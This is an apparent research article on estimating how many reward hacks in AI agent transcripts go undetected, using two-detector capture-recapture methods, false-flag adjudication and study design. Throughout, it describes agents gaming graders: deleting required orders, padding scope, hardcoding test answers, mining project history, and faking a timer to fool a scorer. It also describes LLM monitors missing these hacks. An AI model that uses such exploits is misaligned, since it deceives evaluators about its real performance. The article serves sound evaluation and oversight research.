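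Zhong and colleagues also found a previously unreported exploit of that kind. In Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite deleted code, the project's history still contained the original code. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. Until then, a judge and a reviewer who both considered it normal to look through a project's history could have agreed on every other hack and produced a small, precise estimate of undetected hacks, even though both had missed this one.

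The researchers found it with a tool that compares groups of agents and points people to actions that one group performs unusually often, followed by less than ten minutes of human review. A person using such a tool looks for unusual behaviour, while a judge matches behaviour against a description of cheating, so the two may miss different things. However, a model writes the tool's two-line summary of each action. Reviewers can open the original text, but those who read only the summaries partly rely on another model's judgement of what was important.

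How much that matters depends on how similar the mistakes of different models are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli recorded which items each model got wrong and calculated the average correlation between the errors of two models, which was 0.391. The number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

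k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

where k is the number of judges. For nine judges this is 9 / 4.13, or 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

The average correlation was only slightly lower for two models from different developers (about 0.39) than for two from the same developer (about 0.44). In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different developers. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

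The same correlation would make a capture-recapture estimate too low. If two detectors each have recall p and their misses have correlation φ, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is on average p / (p + φ(1 − p)) times the true total. With φ at 0.391, the estimate is 9% too low when both recalls are 80%, 28% too low at 50% and 61% too low at 20%. The odds ratio is between 5 and 8 at all three recalls. These figures assume that models' misses on reward hacks are as correlated as their errors about sentences, and Kohli warns that the correlation may be different for code review.

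People's mistakes appear to be less alike than models' mistakes. By the same measure, Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models on the same three data sets. The comparison is approximate because the human figures assume that annotators are interchangeable. People and models still found some of the same items difficult. The models disagreed more on items where people disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.30. A human reviewer is therefore probably a better second detector than another model, but not an independent one.

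Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, reach a similar result for quality ratings. They compared three LLM judges with two decision models, which are classifiers that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. On the answers that one classifier, Jev, got wrong with the most confidence, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, even though they are built very differently from Jev. Independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. On criteria with a rating scale, the models also agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. This may be partly because the models applied the scale more strictly than the people did, which wouldn't necessarily make them miss the same reward hacks.

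If the reviewer reads the original transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts, these studies suggest an odds ratio above 1, and the rough calculation from the effect of commentary gives about 2. An odds ratio of 2 raises the estimated total in the running example from 90 cases to 105. If the reviewer relies on model-written summaries, or is a second LLM judge, the values of 5 to 8 from Kohli's correlation are a more cautious choice, and they raise the estimate to between 150 and 195.

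## What do false flags do to the estimate?

False flags usually make the estimated total too high, whereas positive dependence between the detectors makes it too low. When reward hacking is rare, false flags can inflate the estimate several-fold. An evaluator who enters raw flag counts in the Lincoln-Petersen or Chapman formula treats every flagged honest run as a reward hack.

Medical researchers who use the same formulas on patient records have the same problem. In *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which combines hospital data with reports of drug side effects, the first condition for using the method is that all cases are real and meet the same definition in both sources. *Capture-recapture methodology to study rare conditions using surveillance data* explains that insurance records often fail this condition because doctors enter codes for diseases they suspect or want to rule out, as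 well as for those they have confirmed.

### Why rare hacks make false flags worse

In its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR found 18 reward hacks in 789 runs, a rate of 2.3%, according to Gabor and colleagues. They give a false positive rate of 4.6% (the share of honest runs wrongly flagged) and a false negative rate of 16.7% (the share of hacks missed). A monitor with these rates would catch 15 of the 18 hacks and wrongly flag about 35 of the 771 honest runs. About 70% of its flags would be false, because there are about 43 honest runs for every hack.

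Gabor and colleagues don't explain how METR identified the three misses. If nobody searched all the unflagged runs, there may be others, and 18 would be a lower bound. The calculations below take 18 as the true total.

Suppose a human reviewer searches the same runs and raises no false flags. The reviewer finds 12 of the hacks, 10 of which the monitor also caught. The table shows the estimate with and without the monitor's false flags. The intervals are the log intervals with 0.5 added to each count.

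| | Monitor | Reviewer | Both | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw flags | 50 | 12 | 10 | 60 | 54 to 97 |
| Confirmed cases | 15 | 12 | 10 | 18 | 17 to 30 |

Counting the monitor's false flags as real cases makes the reviewer seem to miss far more than they do. The reviewer found 10 of the monitor's 15 true cases, or 67%, but only 10 of the monitor's 50 flags, or 20%. Treating the reviewer's 12 cases as 20% of the total gives an estimate of 60, and the interval around it lies entirely above the true total.

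Each false flag that only the monitor raises adds 12/10 = 1.2 cases to the estimate, so the 35 false flags add 42. In general, a false flag on only one list adds 1 divided by that detector's estimated recall. When only one detector raises false flags, the estimate is too high by a factor of that detector's total flags divided by its true flags, here 50/15, or about 3.3.

That share depends heavily on how common reward hacking is. The next table applies the same error rates to 1,000 runs, again with a second detector that raises no false flags.

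| True hacks in 1,000 runs | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true | Estimate from raw flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 46 | 8% | 60 |
| 23 | 19 | 45 | 30% | 77 |
| 100 | 83 | 41 | 67% | 150 |
| 500 | 417 | 23 | 95% | 528 |

The false flags add about 50 cases in each of the first three rows, which is half the true number when there are 100 hacks but eleven times the true number when there are 5. Even a much better monitor would have this problem on METR's runs. Gabor and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 1% for GPT-5 as a judge on their own benchmark. That rate, with the same recall, would produce about 8 false flags and an estimate of 27 instead of 18.

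Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022) simulated false flags in disease registries in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*. Each simulated population had 1,000 people, 100 of them true cases. One source sometimes reported healthy people as cases, while the other tested a random 10% of the population without error.

| Share of the first source's flags that are true | Average Chapman estimate | 95% intervals that contain 100 |
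|---|---|---|
| 72% | 138 | 58% |
| 66% | 149 | 68% |
| 39% | 255 | 0% |
| 33% | 303 | 0% |

The averages are close to 100 divided by the share in the first column. More data made the intervals less reliable by narrowing them around the wrong number. With 72% of the flags true, raising the second source's sample from 5% to 50% of the population reduced the share of intervals containing the true total from 79% to 3%.

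A stricter threshold for flagging would remove some of the false flags. *Capture-recapture methodology to study rare conditions using surveillance data*, for example, counts a patient only after one inpatient code or two outpatient codes, and if necessary only when a specialist made the diagnosis. A stricter threshold also misses more hacks. Capture-recapture can correct for lower recall as long as the detectors remain independent, but it can't correct for the remaining false flags.

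### When both detectors raise false flags

If the reviewer also flags honest runs, the error can be much larger. In the extreme case, both detectors flag at random. Suppose one flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts and the other flags 200. On average they share 20 flags, and the formula gives 100 × 200 / 20 = 1,000. This is the total number of transcripts, T, and the result would be the same if the set contained 5 hacks, 500 or none. The formula estimates how many transcripts could appear on either list, which in this case is all of them, not just the hacks.

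Real detectors are somewhere between this extreme and perfect accuracy. The table shows two monitors that each catch 15 of the 18 hacks in METR's runs, with each monitor's misses independent of the other's.

| False flags | Flags on each list | Overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 12.5 | 18 |
| 35 on each list, at random | 50 | 14.1 | 177 |
| The same 35 on both lists | 50 | 47.5 | 53 |

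In the second row, the false flags make each list more than three times as long but add fewer than 2 shared transcripts, so the estimate is ten times the true total. In the last row, both monitors wrongly flag the same 35 transcripts, which the formula counts as overlap. The monitors therefore appear to have found nearly every case, although most of the transcripts they both flagged are honest work.

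Shared false flags can also make the total too low. In the earlier rare-hack example, the lists held 8 and 6 true cases with 2 in common, and the formula gave 24. If both detectors also flag the same honest run, the counts become 9, 7 and 3, and the estimate falls to 21. The false flag adds one case to the union, but the larger overlap cuts the estimated number of missed cases from 12 to 8. A shared false flag lowers the estimate whenever the estimated number of missed cases is greater than the overlap plus one. In the running example, with an estimated 15 missed cases and an overlap of 30, it raises the estimate from 90 to 90.5.

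Honest runs with suspicious steps are the most likely to be flagged by both detectors. In five of Gabor and colleagues' runs, Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test script after its solution had passed, apparently to clean up. In another run, Claude Code calculated an answer correctly, then compared it with a list of known test values so that it could print the answer to the number of decimal places the tests required. GPT-5 flagged this as reward hacking, but the researchers decided that the step only formatted the answer. A person reading quickly could easily have made the same mistake as GPT-5.

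### Adjudicating the flags

An evaluator can remove false flags by reading every transcript that either detector flagged, then recalculating n1, n2 and m from the confirmed cases. In the example based on METR's runs, the monitor and the reviewer together flag 52 of the 789 transcripts, so only those 52 need to be read. Keeping only the 17 confirmed cases lowers the estimate from 60 to 18.

Researchers don't always examine whether their cases are real. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* covers nine capture-recapture studies, only three of which did. Two of them reviewed patient records or discharge summaries, and the third tested how the total changed with the assumed share of true cases. False cases can greatly inflate the total. For mucormycosis, a rare fungal infection, medical experts confirmed only 36% of 179 cases identified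 from hospital codes. If the second source had contained no false cases, using the codes unchecked would have made the total 2.8 times too high.

When there are too many flags to check, checking a random sample can be enough. Ge and colleagues did this for breast cancer recurrences among 1,029 patients in Atlanta. Hospitals had reported 83 recurrences. Registrars reviewed the full medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 recurrences, including 14 that the hospitals had reported. Chapman's formula gives a total of 178. But the hospitals had reported recurrences in 17 of the 200 patients, and the registrars confirmed only 14 of those reports (82%). Correcting for the false reports lowers the estimate to 156.

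The correction has to treat shared flags separately from flags that only one detector raised. In the METR example, 30% of the monitor's flags are true overall, but all 10 flags on the shared transcripts are true and only 5 of the other 40 are. Applying 30% to both the monitor's list and the overlap would reduce them to 15 and 3 and leave the estimate at 15 × 12 / 3 = 60. Sampling also adds uncertainty when true flags are scarce. If someone read only 20 of the 40 transcripts that the monitor alone had flagged, they would find two or three hacks on average but could easily find one or four, which would put the estimated total at about 14 or 22. It is better to read all the flagged transcripts when there are so few.

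### What the adjudicator should know

The adjudicator shouldn't know which detector flagged a transcript, or whether both did. Someone who trusts people more than models might be too quick to accept the reviewer's flags and reject the judge's. Someone who sees that both detectors flagged a transcript might confirm it without reading closely. The table shows how different errors would change the running example, where the true total is 90.

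| Adjudicator's error | Both | Judge only | Reviewer only | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 15 | 90 |
| Rejects a tenth of the true cases in every group | 27 | 27 | 13.5 | 81 |
| Rejects 10 true cases that only the judge found | 30 | 20 | 15 | 75 |
| Confirms 5 false flags that only the reviewer raised | 30 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Confirms 5 false flags that both raised | 35 | 30 | 15 | 93 |

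If the adjudicator is too strict with every group, the estimated total falls by the same proportion and the estimated recalls don't change. Being too strict with only one detector's flags also distorts the recalls. In the third row, the reviewer appears to have found 60% of the judge's cases instead of 50%, so the estimated number of missed cases falls from 15 to 10.

To hide which detector flagged each run, an evaluator can merge the lists, shuffle them and remove the detectors' scores and comments. The judge's written explanation is hard to disguise, but without it the adjudicator may not know where to look in a very long transcript. A note giving only the relevant step numbers, in the same format for both detectors, would help without revealing the source. The reviewer shouldn't adjudicate, since they would recognise their own flags and have already decided that those runs contain hacks.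 The adjudicator may also need the grader's records to confirm that an exploit worked, as in BenchShield's robot-control case.

Published studies often skip blinding or don't report it. Of the 19 validation studies in the French review, only one stated that the people classifying the records didn't know the algorithm's result.

### When people disagree about what counts

Adjudication requires a definition of reward hacking that people can apply consistently. Gabor and colleagues found many programs that they called heuristic solutions, which use a shortcut that passes many of the tests but doesn't solve the general problem. One program by Claude Code tried every possibility for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger, with a comment that most large test cases probably had the answer 0. The researchers classified such programs as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, because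 they might be the agent's best attempt.

The measured rate of reward hacking can depend heavily on whether heuristic solutions count. On the 145 problems with valid tests, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, hardcoded test answers in 2.1% of its submissions and wrote heuristic solutions in 20.7%. Counting both would raise its rate of reward hacking to 22.8%. For OpenAI's Codex, the rate would rise only from 0.7% to 1.4%. Most of Claude's heuristic solutions failed the visible tests and so didn't earn the high score that reward hacking requires, but about a fifth passed. Gabor and colleagues suggest that heuristic solutions may also explain METR's higher false positive rate, if its monitor's prompt didn't separate them from reward hacks. In that case, another adjudicator might count some of the 35 false flags as reward hacks.

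The other nine problems, which Gabor and colleagues call ambiguous, have flawed tests. In one, the task was to find any pair of numbers that met certain conditions. For the simplest input, any positive integer paired with 1 is correct, but the test accepts only 20250126 and 1. An agent that hardcodes this pair has copied a valid answer from the tests. Codex hardcoded answers on four of the nine ambiguous problems and only one of the other 145, so most of its confirmed cases depend on how the adjudicator treats flawed tests. Gabor and colleagues count these cases as reward hacking but acknowledge that someone could reasonably call some of them benign.

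The adjudicator can mark such cases as disputed, and the evaluator can then calculate the total with and without them. Suppose 4 of the 5 hacks only the monitor caught in METR's runs were disputed. The estimate would be 18 with them and 11 × 12 / 10 = 13.2 without them. As with any change of definition, the total that includes disputed cases is valid only if both detectors searched for cases of that kind.

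People given the same instructions can also disagree. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) tested automatic labels on transcripts of agents solving arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong value. One detector labeled a result as verified if it found a repeated calculation. One of the researchers reviewed 81 transcripts for which this label could be compared and agreed with the detector on 67 (83%).

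Most of the transcripts contained no verification, however, so two people labelling almost everything "no" would agree often by chance. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The human reviewer found verification in 6 of the 81 transcripts. The detector missed 2 of those and wrongly reported verification in 12 others, for a total of 16. The two therefore agreed on 67 transcripts, or 82.7%. Chance agreement is (16 × 6 + 65 × 75) / 81², or 75.8%. κ is therefore (0.827 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758) = 0.29, which the researchers describe as only fair.

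For capture-recapture, the share of flags that are true matters more than κ. The reviewer and the detector agreed on 83% of labels, but the reviewer confirmed only 4 of the detector's 16 positive labels (25%). If those 16 had been one detector's flags, and a second detector had raised no false ones, the estimated total would have been four times too high. Ten of the 14 disagreements came from one model, nemotron-3-ultra, so comparing models by their labels could also have been misleading. Some of the wrongly credited transcripts came from agents stuck in a loop, repeating a calculation without checking anything.

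These labels were about checking a tool's output, not reward hacking, so the κ of 0.29 doesn't estimate how well a judge and an adjudicator would agree about hacks. The reviewer could also see the automatic labels and confirmed all of them in a single step for 67 of the 90 transcripts in the full review, which probably increased the agreement.

Adeniji and colleagues then had two people label 40 randomly chosen transcripts without seeing the automatic labels or each other's. The two agreed about verification on 30 of the 40, and κ was again 0.29. One person's κ with the detector was 0.28, and the other's was −0.18, which is worse than chance. People also found it hard to say what counted as verification, so the detector was not the only source of the low agreement. The two people and the detector all agreed on whether the final answer was correct in every transcript.

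An evaluator can use that difference when writing instructions for adjudicators. Adjudicators can check the records to answer "Did the agent edit the test file?" and "Did the edit change the score?", but "Did the agent cheat?" depends more on opinion. Having two people adjudicate separately shows how much their judgments still differ. If one confirms the counts of 15, 12 and 10 and the other accepts two more of the flags that only the monitor raised, their estimated totals are 18 and 20.4, and the evaluator can report both.

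## How close does the estimate come when the true number is known?

To test the estimate, an evaluator needs a set of agent runs where the number containing reward hacking is known independently of the detectors. Kezendirane (2026) built such a set in *Hacking or Just Failing?* but did not apply capture-recapture to it, so the estimates below are new calculations from the published counts. The detectors are language models and a rule-based check, so the results show how the formula performs when real detectors miss cases, but not how well it would perform with an LLM judge and a human reviewer.

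### A task with known exploits

The agent in this study compares orders with delivery records. For each of four required orders, it has to record the quantity that arrived and cite the right evidence, and then submit a report. It sees a score equal to the share of orders on its submitted list that it has marked complete. Two of its tools let it cheat. The first removes orders from the list, so an agent that finishes two orders and removes the other two scores 100%. The second marks an order complete whether or not the agent has done the work.

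A labelling program replays each run in a fresh copy of the simulator and checks every action for either exploit. It then undoes the exploit in the final state and recalculates the score. Putting the two removed orders back, for example, lowers the score from 100% to 50%, which shows that removing them inflated it. These labels don't depend on anyone's reading of the transcript. They cover only the exploits Kezendirane thought to check for, but the agent had just ten tools and couldn't run code, so it had few opportunities for others.

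Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, produced 60 runs. By the labels, 14 contain an attempt at one of the two exploits, 35 are honest failures and 9 are honest successes. Kezendirane left out the remaining two runs, which contain only a failed attempt at a third exploit. Two of the 14 attempts didn't raise the score, so they don't meet the definition of reward hacking used so far. The published counts of what each detector caught include them, however, so the true total below is 14.

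Three language models then monitored the runs: Llama 8B again, the smaller Llama 3B, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A narrow prompt defined manipulation as only the two known exploits, and a broad prompt defined it as any action that raises the score without real progress. The monitors read either a plain log of the agent's actions and their results or an annotated log that also showed changes such as which orders had left the list. The fourth detector was a rule check that tested directly for the two exploits.

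### Fourteen exploits and five pairs of detectors

The table pairs Gemini with each of the other detectors. The counts include only true exploits, as if a perfect adjudicator had removed the false flags. Gemini uses the broad prompt in every row, and the monitors read the annotated log in all but the third.

| Detectors | Exploits each found | Found by both | Lincoln-Petersen estimate (true total 14) |
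|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B (broad prompt) and Gemini | 4 and 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 8B (narrow prompt) and Gemini | 13 and 9 | 8 or 9 | 14.6 or 13 |
| Llama 8B (narrow prompt) and Gemini, plain log | 10 and 11 | 7 to 10 | 15.7 to 11 |
| Rule check and Gemini | 14 and 9 | 9 | 14 |
| Llama 3B (broad prompt) and Gemini | 0 and 9 | 0 | undefined |

Kezendirane reports that, with the broad prompt, Gemini caught all four exploits that Llama 8B caught plus five more. In the second and third rows, the totals give only a range for the overlap. Two detectors that find 13 and 9 of 14 exploits must have at least 13 + 9 − 14 = 8 in common, and at most 9. The study's released logs of individual judgements would give the exact overlaps.

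With the broad prompt, neither monitor caught 5 of the 14 exploits, but the estimated total is 9, which implies that they missed none. Chapman's formula also gives 9, with a standard error of zero. If the two failed attempts were left out, the true total would be 12 and the estimate would still be too low, because it would equal Gemini's count, somewhere from 7 to 9.

An evaluator might hope to notice the problem because one list sits entirely inside the other. But if the monitors were independent, four exploits drawn at random from the 14 would all be among Gemini's nine with probability

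(9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (14 × 13 × 12 × 11) ≈ 13%

That happens too often to be good evidence of dependence, and the five missing cases might be due to chance. Independent lists of 4 and 9 exploits would most often share three, which would give an estimate of 12.

Trying different values of the odds ratio θ does not help either, because an estimate of zero missed cases stays at zero for all of them. The log interval with 0.5 added to each count runs from 9 to 40, which includes the true total, so an evaluator with these counts should report that range instead of the estimate.

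Gemini's list is also entirely contained in the rule check's list, and the standard error is again zero. Here the estimate of 14 is correct, because the rule check found every case. It is impossible to tell from the counts alone that this estimate is right and the earlier one is wrong. The rule check was almost certain to find every case because it uses the same two conditions as the labels. Evaluators of ordinary transcripts seldom have such a detector.

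Llama 3B caught nothing with the broad prompt. When one detector catches nothing, Chapman's formula estimates the total as the other detector's count, which here is 9, although five more exploits went undetected.

Changing Llama 8B's prompt from broad to narrow raises the number of hacks it catches from 4 to 13 and brings the estimate close to the truth, whichever of the two overlaps is correct. But with the narrow prompt, Llama 8B also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures and 4 of the 9 honest successes, and Gemini flagged one honest failure. An adjudicator would have to read between 37 and 39 of the 58 runs to remove these false flags, and might as well read all 58. With the broad prompt, the two monitors flagged only 10 runs between them.

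Without adjudication, the estimate would be about three times the true number. The raw lists hold 37 and 10 flags and have 8 to 10 in common, which would give an estimated total of 37 to 46.

### An exploit that both detectors miss

The third exploit in the study is scope padding, in which the agent adds orders that aren't part of the task. An agent that has finished two of its four required orders scores 50%. If it then adds and completes two easy orders, it has finished four of six and scores 67%, with no further progress on the required work. Neither prompt mentions padding, and the rule check doesn't test for it.

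Kezendirane wrote scripts that simulated 50 runs: 10 with known exploits, 5 with padding and 35 honest. The rule check and Gemini each caught all 10 known exploits and none of the padding. With n1, n2 and m all equal to 10, both formulas give a total of 10, again with a standard error of zero, although the true total is 15.

Two independent detectors that each found 10 of 15 exploits would find the same 10 only about once in 3,000 searches. An evaluator who knew the total would see that these detectors aren't independent, but one who sees only the three counts has no reason to suspect it, because two detectors with perfect recall would also agree perfectly. Even the log interval fails here, because the two empty cells push its upper limit above 14,000 for a set of 50 runs.

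In 16 of its 20 judgements on these five runs, Gemini correctly described the padding with extra orders but classified the run as an incomplete task. It did so even with the broad prompt, whose definition covers padding. Someone reading Gemini's explanations for unflagged runs could have found the exploit, which the counts don't reveal.

Llama 8B, with the narrow prompt and the plain log, flagged all five padding runs and none of the honest ones. Pairing it with Gemini instead of the rule check would have changed the result. If Llama 8B also caught k of the 10 known exploits, the estimate would be 10 × (k + 5) / k, which is exactly 15 if it caught all 10. If it caught 7, about the same rate as on the 60 earlier runs, the estimate would be about 17.

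### Mixing known and unfamiliar exploits

To check the padding result, Kezendirane scripted 25 new padding runs and 25 honest runs with the same number of unfinished orders. With the plain log, Llama 8B flagged all 25 padding runs and none of the honest ones. Gemini and the rule check flagged none of the padding runs.

Pooling these 25 exploits with the 14 from the earlier runs gives a set with a true total of 39. The study didn't analyse the two groups together, so this is a constructed example. The proportions of the two groups are arbitrary, but agents do sometimes attempt the unfamiliar exploit more often than the known ones. When Llama 3B did a version of the task 300 times, it attempted padding in 9 runs and the two known exploits in 4, though just one attempt of each kind raised the score.

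The table shows what each pair would find in the pooled set, using the counts for the plain log.

| Detectors | Exploits each found | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimate (true total 39) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check and Gemini | 14 and 11 | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| Rule check and Llama 8B | 14 and 35 | 10 | 39 | 49 |
| Llama 8B and Gemini | 35 and 11 | 7 to 10 | 39 to 36 | 55 to 38.5 |

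The rule check and Gemini miss the same 25 exploits, so their estimate is 64% too low. The other two pairs tend to overestimate. The rule check and Llama 8B together found all 39 exploits, but the formula gives 49. It estimates Llama 8B's recall from the rule check's list, where Llama 8B found 10 of 14 exploits, or 71%, and divides Llama 8B's 35 finds by that figure. The 71% is too low for the full set because Llama 8B found every padding exploit. The log interval, from 41 to 79, excludes the true total.

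For Llama 8B and Gemini, the estimate is more accurate if they missed some exploits than if they missed none. If they shared 10 exploits, they missed 3, and the formula estimates 2.5. If they shared only 7, they missed none, and the formula estimates 16. The estimate of 38.5 is close to the true number because two errors cancel. In that case, the monitors mostly caught the same known exploits, which lowers the estimate, but only one of them recognised padding, which raises it.

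An adjudicator could also wrongly reject these flags, because Llama 8B flagged every padding run for a false reason. In all 25 of its explanations for the new runs, the stated reason was that the agent had removed required orders from the list, when it had added extra ones. An adjudicator who checked only for removed orders would find none and could reject the flag. If all 25 were rejected, Llama 8B's list would shrink to 10 confirmed cases, and its estimate with Gemini would fall to between 11 and 15.7. Adjudicators therefore need to examine the whole run, not just the detector's explanation.

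### Why MALT has no known total

METR's MALT transcript collection is much larger than this set, and its software and research tasks are more realistic. But it can't supply a true total, because its 103 unprompted reward hacks are only the ones the original searches found.

No one has thoroughly checked about three quarters of the transcripts. METR presumes these 8,229 runs are benign and expects about 6% of the labels to be wrong, which is nearly 500 runs. Many of those may involve other behaviours that MALT labels, such as giving up early, but if a fifth were unprompted reward hacks, the true number would be about twice the 103 already found. METR warns that the label frequencies aren't a meaningful base rate, because the choice of runs to review depended on things like unusual scores.

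METR tested several monitors on the reviewed transcripts, and the best caught 87% of the reward hacks at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of benign runs. The 87% covers only hacks that some earlier search had found, so the monitor probably catches a smaller share of all hacks.

Some of the misses had little to do with how hard the hack was to detect. In one run, the agent was supposed to make a program faster but instead replaced the clock function so that the scoring script would measure only a thousandth of the elapsed time. A comment in the agent's code explained the trick, yet a monitor based on o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10. A human reviewer would have a good chance of catching a hack like this, so missing it distorts a capture-recapture estimate less than missing a subtle one.

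An evaluator could run two monitors on MALT's 2,690 manually reviewed transcripts and compare the estimate with the number of labelled hacks. This would show how often both monitors miss the same known hacks. The comparison would probably make the method look more accurate than it is, because it would leave out the hacks that are hardest to find.

### Software inspections with known defects

Software engineers have tested the same formulas on pairs of human readers. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, used data from NASA professionals who separately searched for defects in eight requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Each document contained between 15 and 29 known defects. Two people compared the inspectors' lists so that different descriptions of one defect counted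 only once. False flags weren't an issue because the experimenters already knew the defects.

Six to eight people inspected each document, and Briand and colleagues calculated estimates for every possible pair of inspectors, 139 pairs in all. Lincoln-Petersen gave an estimate for only 112, presumably because the inspectors in the other 27 pairs had no defect in common. Chapman's formula gave one for all 139.

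Both formulas had median errors above 20%, the most that Briand and colleagues considered acceptable. The estimates were generally too low, as theory predicts when some defects are easier to find than others. Part of the shortfall may have arisen because Chapman's formula runs low when lists are short, and Lincoln-Petersen leaves out the pairs whose small overlap would have pointed to a high total. The researchers found none of the estimators they tested satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With three, an estimator that allows for differences in difficulty was still 27% too low at the median. They also cite a study in which inspectors' own guesses about how much they had found had a median error of zero.

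These documents had about as many defects as Kezendirane's first set had exploits, and the readers were experienced and didn't influence one another. A judge and a human reviewer may differ more in what they miss than two inspectors do, which would reduce the error. But the NASA results are a reason to expect too low an estimate, even when the evaluator keeps the detectors from influencing each other and removes every false flag.

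The accuracy an evaluator needs depends on the decision the estimate will inform. In *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated pairs of inspectors searching documents with 30 defects and checked whether the estimate led to the right choice about inspecting a document again. Chapman's formula did best, and using it worked better than the common practice of never repeating an inspection.

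They explain why a poor estimate can be good enough for deciding when to stop inspecting. Suppose an organisation wants inspections to find at least 57% of defects, and two inspectors have found 20 of 30, or 67%. An estimate that is 20% too low puts the total at 24 and the share found at 83%. Both shares are above 57%, so the organisation is right to stop despite the error.

Large differences in difficulty between defects can lead to the wrong decision. In one of the simulated settings, 10 of the 30 defects are easy and 20 are hard, and each inspector has a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. On average, the pair finds about 12 defects, or 41%. With the expected counts, Lincoln-Petersen gives a total of 14.6, which implies that the pair found 84%, so the organisation would stop when it should search again. If the chances are instead 48% for easy defects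 and 32% for hard ones, the estimate is 28.8 and the decision is correct.

In the scripted runs, the rule check and Gemini appeared to have found every exploit but had found only two thirds of them. An evaluator who wanted to find at least 80% would therefore make the same mistake and stop too soon.

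## How should a two-detector study be designed, and when is another method better?

Most of the errors described so far come from decisions an evaluator makes before or during the search, and no formula can correct them afterwards. A study can avoid the preventable ones by following these steps in order.

1. Freeze the set of transcripts and write down the definition of reward hacking, including whether failed attempts count. Use the planning formula with rough guesses for the recalls to check that the set is large enough.
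2. Give both detectors the same material, including the grader's records if they exist. Drop any transcript that one of them could not read in full.
3. Keep each detector's flags from the other until both have finished. This also means that nobody revises the judge's prompt after seeing what the reviewer found. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of recommendations for products that don't exist, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict and so drew the human labels toward it.
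4. Record which transcript each flag refers to.
5. Have a third person adjudicate every transcript on either list without knowing who flagged it.
6. Sort the confirmed cases by type of exploit and by agent, using labels that don't depend on who found them.
7. Calculate Chapman's estimate and a log interval for the whole set, and for any group with an overlap of about seven or more.
8. Recalculate the total for a range of odds ratios, chosen before anyone compares the lists.

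Step 4 takes almost no effort and greatly reduces the amount of data needed. In one of Gadrich and Katriel's examples, two inspectors find 40% and 70% of the defects on 100 items that have 10 defects each on average. The standard error of the estimated average is about 2.2 without a record of which defects both inspectors saw, and would be about 0.4 with one.

The evaluator should publish the three cell counts as well as the total. A reader who thinks the odds ratio is 3 can work out a total of 120 from the running example's counts of 30, 30 and 15, but not from the estimate of 89.5 alone. A full report would also give the number of transcripts, the counts for each type of exploit, the flags that the adjudicator rejected from each list, and any disputed cases. It would describe the judge's model, prompt and threshold, what each detector could see, and how long the reviewer spent on each transcript.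 The headline result would be a total and an interval for each odds ratio considered, not just for independence.

### Reading a random sample

The human search takes the most time. At ten minutes per transcript, searching 1,000 transcripts would take about 167 hours, while searching a random sample of 200 would take about 33.

In the running example, 200 random transcripts contain 18 of the 90 hacks on average, including 12 of the judge's 60. A reviewer who recognises half of the 18 finds 9, 6 of which are on the judge's list. Lincoln-Petersen gives 60 × 9 / 6 = 90, as before, and Chapman's formula gives 61 × 10 / 7 − 1, or about 86. The standard error rises from 6.4 to about 16, and the log interval widens to 70 to 179.

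The reviewer now finds a hack only if its transcript is in the sample and they recognise the hack. Random selection gives every hack a 20% chance of being in the sample, whether or not the judge found it, but doesn't change the chance that the reviewer recognises it. In the earlier example with 60 blatant and 40 subtle hacks, the reviewer recognised 90% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. If they read a random 200 transcripts and recognise hacks at the same rates, the estimate is still about 73 on average, when the true total is 100.

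A smaller sample can help if the reviewer uses the time saved to read more slowly. Suppose careful reading raises their recall to 100% of the blatant hacks and 90% of the subtle ones. They then find about 19 of the 20 hacks in the sample, 12 of them shared with the judge, and the estimate is 97. Its standard error is about 13, compared with 2 for the quick search of all 1,000 transcripts, but the quick search's estimate is 27 too low.

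### What an anchor stream guarantees

Epidemiologists have studied this design in detail. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (Lyles, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a retirement community that offers residents a voluntary test for a disease. People who feel ill are more likely to take it, so the results don't show how common the disease is. After voluntary testing closes, staff test a random sample of all residents, called the anchor stream.

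The random sample makes the two searches independent, so Lincoln-Petersen and Chapman's formula are valid. It also allows a more precise estimate. If ψ is the share of the population in the random sample, then

N ≈ n1 + (reviewer only) / ψ

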